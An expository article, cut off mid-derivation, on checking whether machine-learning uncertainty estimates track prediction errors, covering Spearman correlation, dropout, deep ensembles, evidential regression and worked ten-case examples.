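# Testing whether a model's uncertainty tracks its errors: Spearman correlation, error-retention curves and mutual information

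## What it means for uncertainty to track error

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how far a prediction may be from the truth. A regression model predicts a number, such as the energy of a molecule or the price of a house, and many regression models also return an uncertainty for each prediction. That uncertainty is useful only if it is related to the model's errors. To check this, researchers run the model on test cases with known true values and compare the stated uncertainties with the actual errors, usually using Spearman correlation, error-retention curves and mutual information. Interpreting these measures correctly requires knowing how a correct uncertainty would behave, which is less neat than most people expect.

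### Errors and uncertainty scores

The error of a prediction is its difference from the true value, and the absolute error is the size of that difference. If the truth is 11, a prediction of 14 and a prediction of 8 both have an absolute error of 3. In practice, the "true value" is a reference value from a measurement or a more exact calculation, and it may be uncertain too. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) accounts for this by comparing the error with the combined uncertainty $\sqrt{u_V^2 + u_R^2}$, where $u_V$ is the model's uncertainty and $u_R$ is the reference's.

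An uncertainty score is the single number per prediction that a researcher tests against the absolute error. It is often a standard deviation, but it can be something looser, such as the distance between a new case and the training data. An error belongs to one prediction and is known only after someone compares that prediction with the reference. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* (Frömbgen, Surzhikova and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty in terms of the distribution of the error before anyone has made that comparison.

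Researchers commonly split uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which they attribute to noise in the data, and an epistemic part, which they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. More data or a better model should reduce the epistemic part, but more data will not remove the aleatoric part. The split can be hard to apply. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, count the inexactness of the quantum-mechanical approximation behind the training data as aleatoric. But Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, point out that such a calculation gives the same energy every time for the same molecule. The labels therefore contain no noise in the ordinary sense, and the model learns as "noise" whatever it has failed to fit.

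The definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict as well. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) lists definitions in use based on densities, information and variances, which are distinct quantities. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives an example of the conflict. A learner has narrowed the probability of some event to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the learner's candidate beliefs, but close to zero if it means how many candidates remain.

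*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two popular definitions of epistemic uncertainty cannot both hold. One defines it as the information that a label would give about the unknowns in the model, and the other as whatever vanishes as training data accumulate. The paper constructs a case in which a hidden bit fixes the answer. No amount of ordinary training data reveals the bit, though a single observation of another kind would. Uncertainty about the bit is therefore wholly epistemic by the first definition and not epistemic at all by the second. For testing, the sensible course is to follow Tolloso and colleagues, who treat "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as working labels for two computed quantities and check each of them, and their sum, against the errors.

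### Ranking and calibration

Uncertainty scores can match a model's errors in order or in size. Ranking quality is how well the order of the scores matches the order of the absolute errors. Calibration is how well the stated size of the uncertainty matches the actual spread of the errors.

Suppose a model states an uncertainty of 1 for some predictions, 2 for others and 4 for the rest, and the errors in those groups have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying every score by ten preserves their order, so any statistic that uses only the order stays the same, but the scores are no longer calibrated. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of two stated standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time. After the multiplication, that interval extends twenty actual standard deviations each way and practically always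 contains the true value.

A model can just as easily fail in the reverse way, by attaching the same uncertainty to every case. Dai and colleagues note that this uncertainty counts as perfectly calibrated if it matches the overall spread of the model's errors. However, it can't help anyone tell a good prediction from a bad one.

In real models too, uncertainties can become better at ranking errors while becoming worse at matching their size. Tolloso and colleagues trained groups of ten neural networks to predict molecular energies, then tested them on configurations with higher energies than any in the training data for the same molecule. The uncertainties ranked the errors better than they did on familiar configurations, but the calibration error rose about fourfold for networks trained only on scarce, highly accurate energies, and about sevenfold for networks first trained on plentiful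 energies that were easier to compute. This is probably because the errors on high-energy configurations were larger, which made them easier to rank, but the uncertainties had not grown nearly enough to match them. A correction fitted on familiar configurations did not fix this mismatch.

### Errors as random draws

Calibration needs a statement of what the "right" uncertainty would be, and the standard one is a probabilistic model. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, writes it as

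$$E_i = u_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $E_i$ is the error of prediction $i$, $u_i$ is its stated uncertainty, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each error, in other words, is a random draw whose standard deviation is the stated uncertainty. The model does not say that $\varepsilon_i$ is normal. Many authors assume so for convenience, but for the nine chemistry and materials data sets in that paper Pernot had to reject normality: the errors were typically more dispersed than normal draws would be.

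Under this model, a single error reveals little about the size of a prediction's uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed, a prediction with an uncertainty of 10 has an absolute error below 1 about 8% of the time by chance, even when the uncertainty is correct. A prediction with an uncertainty of 1 almost never has an absolute error above 10. As Pernot repeatedly points out, a large error should therefore come with a large uncertainty, but a small error can come with either a large or a small one.

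The same arithmetic shows how often a correct uncertainty puts two predictions in the wrong order. If the uncertainties are $u_1 < u_2$ and the errors are independent normal draws, the less uncertain prediction has the larger absolute error with probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{u_1}{u_2}\right).$$

The chance that the less uncertain of two predictions has the larger error is close to one half when their uncertainties are nearly equal, 30% when one uncertainty is twice the other, and 20% when it is three times the other. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *Uncertain of uncertainties?* that the highest uncertainties in chemical data are only around three times the lowest. On such data, the least uncertain prediction in the test set would have a larger error than the most uncertain one about one time in five, even if every uncertainty were exactly right.

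Average errors track uncertainty much more closely than single errors do. If errors are normally distributed, many predictions with uncertainty $u$ have a mean absolute error of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,u$, or about $0.8u$, and a root-mean-square error of $u$. Rasmussen and colleagues ran a simulation in which they drew one error from each of ten increasing uncertainties. The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, which would be 1 if their orders matched perfectly, was 0.56. When they drew a hundred errors from each uncertainty and used the average, the correlation was 1.0. A real test set is like the single draw because each prediction has one stated uncertainty and one observed error, which can't be redrawn.

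### Predicting the size of an error or its spread

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, distinguishes uncertainty scores that target the amplitude of errors from those that target their dispersion. An amplitude score estimates the size of a particular error. Ideally, it rises and falls exactly with the absolute error, so a perfect ranking is the natural standard. Computer vision researchers have used many scores of this kind. A dispersion score describes the distribution from which the error comes, usually by its standard deviation, so it cannot predict where in that distribution a particular error will fall.

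A dispersion score estimates the spread of possible errors, so it would be odd for it to equal every absolute error. Every error would then lie exactly one standard deviation from zero, which no plausible error distribution would produce. Monte Carlo dropout (one network run many times with random units off), deep ensembles (several networks trained from different random starts) and evidential models (one network that outputs a distribution over its own mean and variance) normally yield variances, so their scores are dispersion scores. A distance to the training data does not have the units of an error, so it needs conversion before its calibration can be tested.

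Pernot concludes that ranking tests are of limited interest for dispersion scores. Rasmussen and colleagues lean the same way and prefer to compare average errors with average uncertainties in groups of predictions. Their objection is sound against expecting a perfect ranking or treating a modest correlation as failure, but it is a weaker argument against ranking tests themselves. A ranking test suits someone who only wants to know which predictions to check first, provided the standard of comparison is one that a correct uncertainty could reach. Pernot also accepts that ranking matters in active learning, where a model's uncertainties guide the choice of new training data.

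### What different uses require

Choosing which cases to send to a human reviewer requires only that the uncertainty scores rank the cases well. The reviewer has time for a limited number of cases and takes the most uncertain ones, so the scale of the scores does not matter. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured the benefit of review for language models that decide whether a text is harmful. Each of these decisions is either right or wrong, but the same reasoning applies to errors that vary in size. When the less confident half of the items went to a reviewer, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo-2-7B was the best calibrated of the five models in Hu's main ranking but gained the least from review. It started with more errors to remove, about 32%, and still got 24.7% wrong on the half it kept. Hu also rescaled each model's confidence with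 one fitted number. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the results of review, because the order of the items stayed the same.

Choosing which data to label next is similar. Tolloso and colleagues used their networks' uncertainty to select 500 new training examples from a pool of 2,500 high-energy configurations. Selecting by uncertainty rather than at random helped the pretrained networks more than those trained from scratch, even though the pretrained networks were worse calibrated on that kind of configuration. A single round of selection is limited evidence, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that calibration is what makes an uncertainty useful for gathering data.

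Even when only the order of the uncertainties matters, different users may care about different parts of it. Chemists who screen a large library for a few promising molecules need the low uncertainties to be reliable, because they choose their final candidates from the molecules that have them. Rasmussen and colleagues argue that in active learning the score should work reasonably well across its range and especially for the highest uncertainties, because the most uncertain molecules are the most likely to enter the next round of training.

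Anyone who reports "12 ± 3, with 95% confidence" is making a claim about the size of the error, which a ranking of uncertainties cannot support. Testing that claim means checking coverage. Over many cases, the true value should fall inside the 95% interval 95% of the time, inside the 50% interval half of the time, and so on for every level. Frömbgen and colleagues explain that uncertainties that are too small lead a laboratory to trust the model too far, run too few experiments and miss important cases, while uncertainties that are too large lead it to waste experiments on predictions that were fine. A fixed cut-off, such as "measure anything with an uncertainty above 0.5", also depends on calibration, because 0.5 has to correspond to an actual size of error.

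Intervals can also be the right size on average but too narrow or too wide at particular levels of uncertainty. Rasmussen and colleagues took simulated, well-calibrated data and made the errors 25% too large where the uncertainty was low and 20% too small where it was high. A common check, which compares the overall distribution of errors with the predicted one, detected almost no problem because the two changes cancelled out. In a 2023 primer, Pernot therefore calls for calibration at each level of uncertainty (consistency) and, separately, across different kinds of input (adaptivity). Pernot also notes that using uncertainty to flag unreliable predictions requires less strict calibration than relying on it for one particular molecule.

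### Ten test cases

A small example lets us compute the statistics by hand. Two models, A and B, make the same predictions on ten test cases, so they have the same absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 55. The mean is 10 and the median is 5.5. One case accounts for more than half of the total error, which is common in real test sets. The models differ only in their uncertainty scores, and therefore in how they rank the cases.

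| Place in order of uncertainty (1 = least uncertain) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, model A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 55 |
| Absolute error, model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 55 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The table gives uncertainty ranks, not scores, so it shows how well each model orders its predictions but not how well calibrated it is. Model A is most uncertain about the prediction with an error of 55, but it orders the other nine only loosely. For example, it is more confident about the prediction that is off by 6 than about the one that is off by 1. Model B orders those nine perfectly but ranks the error of 55 fifth. Someone with time to check only the most uncertain prediction would find the error of 55 with model A and an error of 9 with model B. Someone choosing between two of the other nine predictions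 would do better to follow model B.

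## Getting one uncertainty score from each method

The ten-case example took the order of the uncertainties as given. In practice, a researcher has to compute one uncertainty score per prediction from the model's outputs. Monte Carlo dropout gives repeated predictions, a deep ensemble gives several predictions, often each with its own variance, and an evidential network gives four parameters of a probability distribution. Each method allows more than one formula for the score, and the choice can change which predictions rank as most uncertain.

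### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop neural networks from overfitting. At each training step, a random share of the network's units is off, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally all the units are on again when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, keeps the random switching on and runs each input through the network $T$ times. If pass $t$ predicts $\mu_t$, the final prediction is the mean of the passes and the score is their variance:

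$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2.$$

Four passes that return 8, 9, 11 and 12 give a prediction of 10 and a score of $(4+1+1+4)/4 = 2.5$.

Researchers usually read this variance as epistemic uncertainty. It leaves out label noise, so on its own it understates the errors to expect on noisy data. *Transformation Comparison* (2026), a tutorial for the Python library probly, adds the noise variance to the variance over passes. This is easy because the tutorial's data are simulated with a noise variance of 3 everywhere. On real data, the network can output a noise variance alongside each prediction. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order, so leaving out the noise affects the ranking only when some inputs are noisier than others.

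The score also depends heavily on settings that barely affect accuracy. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained networks to predict which of six proteins binds to a stretch of simulated DNA. They used the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability as the score. With 25% dropout in only the last layer, the median score was about 0.00002, and almost 10% of the test cases scored exactly zero, so those cases couldn't be ranked against each other. With dropout in every layer, the median was 0.0035 at a rate of 25% and 0.16 at a rate of 50%. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% throughout.

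The number of passes also matters, because a dropout score from only a few passes partly reflects sampling noise. Saran and colleagues compared rankings from different numbers of passes using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On real RNA data, the ranking from five passes had a tau of 0.78 with the ranking from a hundred, so about 11% of pairs were in opposite orders. With fifty passes, tau was 0.91. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the smaller sets of passes came from the same hundred.

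### Deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble share one architecture and one set of training data. As Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain, only the random elements of training differ, such as the initial weights and the order in which the examples arrive. In the usual regression version, each member outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

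$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $y$ is the true value. This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, a measure of how improbable the label was under the prediction. A larger variance shrinks the second term but increases the first. On average, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the mean squared error, which is how the network can learn a variance that nobody has labelled.

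For an ensemble of $M$ members, the total variance is

$$s^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Suppose five ensemble members predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and their predicted variances average 1.5. The mean prediction is 10, the disagreement (the variance of the five means) is $(1+0+0+0+1)/5 = 0.4$, and the total variance is $0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9$. Some software divides by $M-1 = 4$ instead, giving a disagreement of 0.5 and a total of 2.0. This multiplies every input's disagreement by 1.25, which doesn't change how inputs rank by disagreement but can change how they rank by total variance when two totals are close. If the members output only a mean, the score is the disagreement alone, as with plain Monte Carlo dropout.

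Members of a deep ensemble disagree because of randomness in training, so their disagreement does not reflect how the prediction would have changed with a different sample of training data. Jain and Bates estimated both effects in classification by training ensembles on the full data and on randomly reweighted versions of it. They found that randomness in training accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which helps explain why deep ensembles work despite being so simple.

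Each member takes a lot of compute to train. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members, and expect this to make the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, in particular, less accurate. The effect on the ranking may be modest. In Saran and colleagues' RNA experiments, five members ranked the cases much as all ten did, with a tau of 0.90.

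### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, set out to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network in one pass. The distribution that the network outputs over its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu).$$

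The inverse-gamma distribution covers only positive numbers, so it suits a variance. Its parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe what the network has learned about the noise. The best guess of the mean is $\gamma$, which also serves as the prediction. The parameter $\nu$ describes how firm that guess is, roughly as if it were the average of $\nu$ earlier observations. The network has one output for each parameter, with functions that keep $\nu$ and $\beta$ above 0 and $\alpha$ above 1. The uncertainties follow directly:

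$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \operatorname{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, the aleatoric variance is $4/2 = 2$, the epistemic variance is $4/(2\times 2) = 1$, and the total is 3.

The training data contain labels but no true values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so the loss averages over everything these two might be. The result is a Student-t distribution for the label, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. Its centre is $\gamma$, its squared scale is $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$, and it has $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, the number that sets how heavy the tails are. The full loss for one example is

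$$-\log \text{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The second term is a regulariser that penalises wrong predictions made with high evidence. It multiplies the size of the error by $2\nu+\alpha$, which Amini and colleagues call the total evidence, and by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. With the numbers above, the evidence is 7, so an error of 3 adds $21\lambda$ to the loss and a perfect prediction adds nothing. According to Amini and colleagues, setting $\lambda$ to zero gives overconfident estimates, and setting it too high inflates the uncertainty.

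The loss sometimes needs further changes in practice. Tan, Wang and McBeth (2024), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction*, found that training with their version of the likelihood was unstable and that the resulting uncertainties did not track the errors. They dropped one of the likelihood's factors, passed the rest through a logistic function and added a squared-error term. Two evidential models can therefore use the same formulas for their scores but learn the parameters from different losses.

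### What the labels leave undetermined

A normal-inverse-gamma distribution has four parameters, one more than a Student-t distribution. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that $\nu$ and $\beta$ can therefore change together without affecting the likelihood. The rows below all have the same $\gamma$, $\alpha = 3$ and the same Student-t distribution for the label.

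| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Evidence $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 13 |

Every row gives every label the same probability, so no number of labels can show which row is right. The epistemic variance differs by a factor of five between the top and bottom rows, while the total stays at 3. A good likelihood on test data therefore doesn't show that the epistemic variance is right. Amini and colleagues reported that their method matched or beat dropout and ensembles on test likelihood, but all four rows would have given the same result.

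Only the regulariser's penalty distinguishes the rows, and it is smallest in the top row, which has the least evidence. If training continued long enough, the regulariser would push $\nu$ towards zero and nearly all of the uncertainty would count as epistemic, whatever the data, but training stops before that. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a cubic curve with noise of standard deviation 3. The aleatoric standard deviation peaked at roughly 0.7, far too low, although the width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3.

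Those networks did assign high epistemic uncertainty to regions without training data, as they should. Meinert and colleagues traced this to the speed of learning. The regulariser lowers $\nu$ faster where the current error is larger, so inputs that the network is slow to fit get a small $\nu$ and a high epistemic score. The errors in the first few rounds of training largely determined the outcome. On this account, the score reflects how quickly the network converged at each point, and only relative differences in it are meaningful.

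Other critics reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, review two earlier papers by Bengs and colleagues. In 2022, Bengs and colleagues required that epistemic uncertainty fall as the sample grows and vanish in the limit, and found convergence problems in evidential classifiers. In 2023, they showed that existing evidential losses are not proper, meaning they do not reliably reward a model for reporting its actual uncertainty.

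Jürgens and colleagues also proposed measuring how much predictions vary across ordinary networks trained on many separately drawn training sets of the same size. An evidential network's epistemic uncertainty should roughly match that variation. In a simulated two-class problem with 100 redrawn training sets, it did not match, and changing $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 made little difference to the mismatch. They describe the regulariser as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. Their theorem about it is fairly weak, since it shows only that some value of $\lambda$ gives a wrong answer at some input. The theorem doesn't rule out that a well-chosen $\lambda$ could come close, and the evidence against this comes from the simulations.

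Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, build on the finding that the epistemic uncertainty learned by evidential methods does not vanish even with infinite data. They think these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which can succeed at practical tasks despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. To address the problem, they propose adding uncertainty about the model itself, but this requires more computation and so gives up some of the method's main advantage.

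The proposed changes to the loss have not removed the basic problem. Meinert and colleagues divided the error in the regulariser by the width of the Student-t distribution, so that noisy regions would no longer look like poorly learned ones. This helped on a simulated example with uneven noise, but they say it does not fix the underlying issue. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses a different fault, which is that the gradient shrinks to zero where the uncertainty is very high, so the network stops learning from those examples. The paper adds a regularising term to correct this, and its experiments support the change. As long as the likelihood stays the same, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still has to come from the added terms.

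### What this means for a ranking

A ranking does not depend on the scale of the scores, so the critique does not show that evidential scores rank errors badly. Meinert and colleagues themselves say that a heuristic that needs little compute can be very useful for deciding which cases to send to a human. Jürgens and colleagues likewise suggest that evidential methods do well in practice because applications mostly need relative uncertainties.

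The likelihood doesn't guarantee the order of inputs by epistemic variance either. Suppose the input in the table, which has a total variance of 3, has $\nu = 2$, so its epistemic variance is 1. A second input has a total variance of 4 and the same $\alpha$. With $\nu = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, its epistemic variance is 2, and it ranks above the first input. With $\nu = 7$ and $\beta = 7$, its epistemic variance is 0.5, and it ranks below. Both settings give the second input the same likelihood. The order depends on the regulariser, the length of training and the random initialisation, so a ranking result for evidential epistemic uncertainty applies to one set of training choices and needs repeating over several seeds.

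The total variance is better justified, because it is the variance of the Student-t distribution that the network fits to the labels. The regulariser also affects it through $\alpha$, but here the likelihood opposes that effect.

An experiment on estimating depth from photographs suggests that much of the method's success comes from label noise leaking into its epistemic score. Meinert and colleagues removed the most uncertain pixels and measured the error on the rest. The original epistemic score behaved almost exactly like the width of the Student-t distribution, which reflects the whole predicted spread of the labels. Using $1/\sqrt{\nu}$, which is supposed to isolate missing knowledge, was less helpful. A good ranking of errors is therefore not evidence that the epistemic score measures what the model doesn't know. Leaked noise can even improve the ranking, since noisy labels produce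 larger errors.

### Choices that change the order

Ranking predictions by total variance instead of epistemic variance can reverse their order. Suppose one prediction has an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5, and another has 1 and 2. The second has the higher epistemic variance, but the first has the higher total variance, 5.5 to 3. When the test labels are noisy, total variance is the natural score to compare with the error, because the error includes the noise. Epistemic variance makes more sense for deciding where new training data would help. If you use whatever each method's code returns, you may easily end up comparing the epistemic variance from dropout with the total variance from an ensemble.

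Taking the square root of each variance to get a standard deviation never changes the order of individual scores, because the larger of two variances also has the larger root. But if a researcher averages the scores of many outputs, such as the pixels in an image, averaging variances can give a different order from averaging standard deviations. For example, an image with two pixels whose standard deviations are 1 and 1 has a mean standard deviation of 1 and a mean variance of 1. An image whose pixels have standard deviations of 0 and 1.8 has a mean standard deviation of 0.9 and a mean variance of 1.62. The first image is more uncertain by mean standard deviation but less uncertain by mean variance.

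Many models predict a transformed version of the quantity of interest. If the transformation only shifts and rescales the labels, converting back multiplies every standard deviation by the same number, and the ranking survives. With a curved transformation, the multiplier depends on the prediction. Tan and colleagues predicted the radiation dose at each point in a patient's body. They mapped a dose $D$ in grays, the unit of absorbed radiation, to $y = (0.9D+10)/100$ and trained the network on the logit of that number, $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$. To get a variance back in squared grays, they multiplied by

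$$\left(\frac{100}{0.9}\,y(1-y)\right)^2.$$

At a predicted dose of 0, $y$ is 0.1 and the multiplier is 100. At about 44 grays, $y$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is about 772. Suppose the variance on the logit scale is 0.04 for a prediction of 0 and 0.01 for a prediction of 44 grays. The variances become 4 and about 7.7 after conversion to the dose scale, so the prediction of 44 grays is now the more uncertain one. If the errors are in grays, the uncertainty scores should therefore be calculated on the dose scale.

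The multiplier comes from treating the curve as a straight line near the prediction, so it works best when the uncertainty is small. Dropout and ensembles that output only means don't need this approximation, because one can convert each pass's or member's prediction back to physical units and then take the variance.

### Scores for classification

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the usual score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is 0 bits when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. For $M$ passes or members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it splits into two parts:

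$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last part, $I$, is the disagreement mutual information. It estimates how much we would learn about the model's parameters from seeing the true label. It requires no labels to compute, unlike error-uncertainty mutual information, which researchers use to test a score against known errors.

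If two members both give one of two classes a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit and the disagreement mutual information is 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues object that disagreement mutual information is not highest when the learner seems to know least. It is only about 0.28 bits when every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, but it can reach 1 bit for the learner described earlier, whose only candidates are 0 and 1. They also argue that the aleatoric part is unreliable whenever the model is uncertain about the probabilities themselves.

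Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that the best measure depends on which model makes the prediction. The entropy of the average prediction suits an ensemble that predicts with that average. If a single network makes the predictions and the others are used only to estimate uncertainty, a measure built around that network better matches its errors on familiar data.

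Some studies use the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability instead of entropy. This score can be expected to give an order similar to that of disagreement mutual information, because Jain and Bates show that for two classes and plenty of data, the mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. The scores can still differ when $p$ is near 0 or 1. For example, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives about five times as much disagreement mutual information at $p = 0.95$ as at $p = 0.5$.

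In Saran and colleagues' genomics experiments, the standard deviation and disagreement mutual information gave similar rankings. Across three tasks and three methods (dropout, deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks), Kendall's tau between them was 0.85 to 0.98, so at least 92% of pairs were in the same order. Entropy agreed less closely with the standard deviation, with a tau that was often above 0.8 but fell to 0.69 for ensembles and 0.40 for dropout on the cell-type identification task.

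## Spearman rank correlation and the highest value to expect

Spearman rank correlation measures how well the order of uncertainty scores matches the order of absolute errors. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, and it is now one of the most common tests of a model's uncertainty. It is easy to compute, but the result is hard to judge because even correct uncertainties usually score well below 1, and the score they would reach depends on the test set.

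### Computing the coefficient

Rank the $N$ test cases by uncertainty, from 1 for the least uncertain to $N$ for the most uncertain. Then rank them by absolute error, from the smallest to the largest. Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. If no cases tie, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$. A coefficient of 1 means that the orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give a coefficient near 0.

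For the ten test cases introduced earlier, the ranks are as follows.

| Uncertainty rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rank, model A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | |
| Squared difference, model A | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Error rank, model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | |
| Squared difference, model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

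Model A's coefficient is $1 - 240/990 = 0.76$, and model B's is $1 - 180/990 = 0.82$.

Tied cases each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose model B gave its fifth and sixth cases the same score. Both would get rank 5.5, and the correlation between the ranks would be 0.85. A program that broke the tie by the order of the cases in the file would return 0.82 or 0.88, depending on which case came first. With ties, the shortcut formula is only approximate, so computing the correlation between the ranks directly is safer. If every case has the same score, the ranks don't vary and the coefficient is undefined.

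### What the coefficient does not measure

The coefficient uses only ranks, so it ignores the scale of the uncertainties. Tolloso and colleagues correlate variances with squared errors, which gives exactly the same coefficient as correlating standard deviations with absolute errors. They value this property because it separates the information in the uncertainty from its magnitude.

The size of a misplaced error doesn't matter either. Model B has the higher coefficient even though it ranks the error of 55 fifth. Changing that error to 10 or 5,500 would leave both coefficients the same. Ranking mistakes also count equally wherever they occur in the order. Starting from a perfect ranking of ten cases, swapping the two least uncertain cases lowers the coefficient by 0.012, and so does swapping the two most uncertain. A reviewer who checks only the most uncertain cases would care much more about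 the second swap.

Small test sets add a lot of chance variation. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the coefficient would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.33 for ten cases and about 0.03 for a thousand. The difference between A and B therefore illustrates the arithmetic but would be weak evidence about two real models.

### Why a correct uncertainty scores below 1

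Researchers often describe a Spearman coefficient of 1 as the ideal. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) treats higher values as better and gives no reference value below 1. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, expect errors to rise steadily with uncertainty when the uncertainty estimate is good. Dai and colleagues expect the same of a well-calibrated model. By contrast, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, did not expect a coefficient of 1, because individual errors also depend on chance.

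We can calculate how far below 1 the coefficient should be from the pairwise probability given earlier, which follows from a short geometric argument. Take two predictions with correct uncertainties $u_i$ and $u_j$, and write their errors as $u_i\varepsilon_i$ and $u_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Case $i$ has the larger absolute error if $|\varepsilon_j|/|\varepsilon_i|$ is less than $u_i/u_j$. Now plot $|\varepsilon_i|$ and $|\varepsilon_j|$ as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. For normal draws, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the angle above the horizontal axis is uniform between 0 and $\pi/2$. Case $i$ has the larger error if that angle is below $\arctan(u_i/u_j)$, which happens with probability

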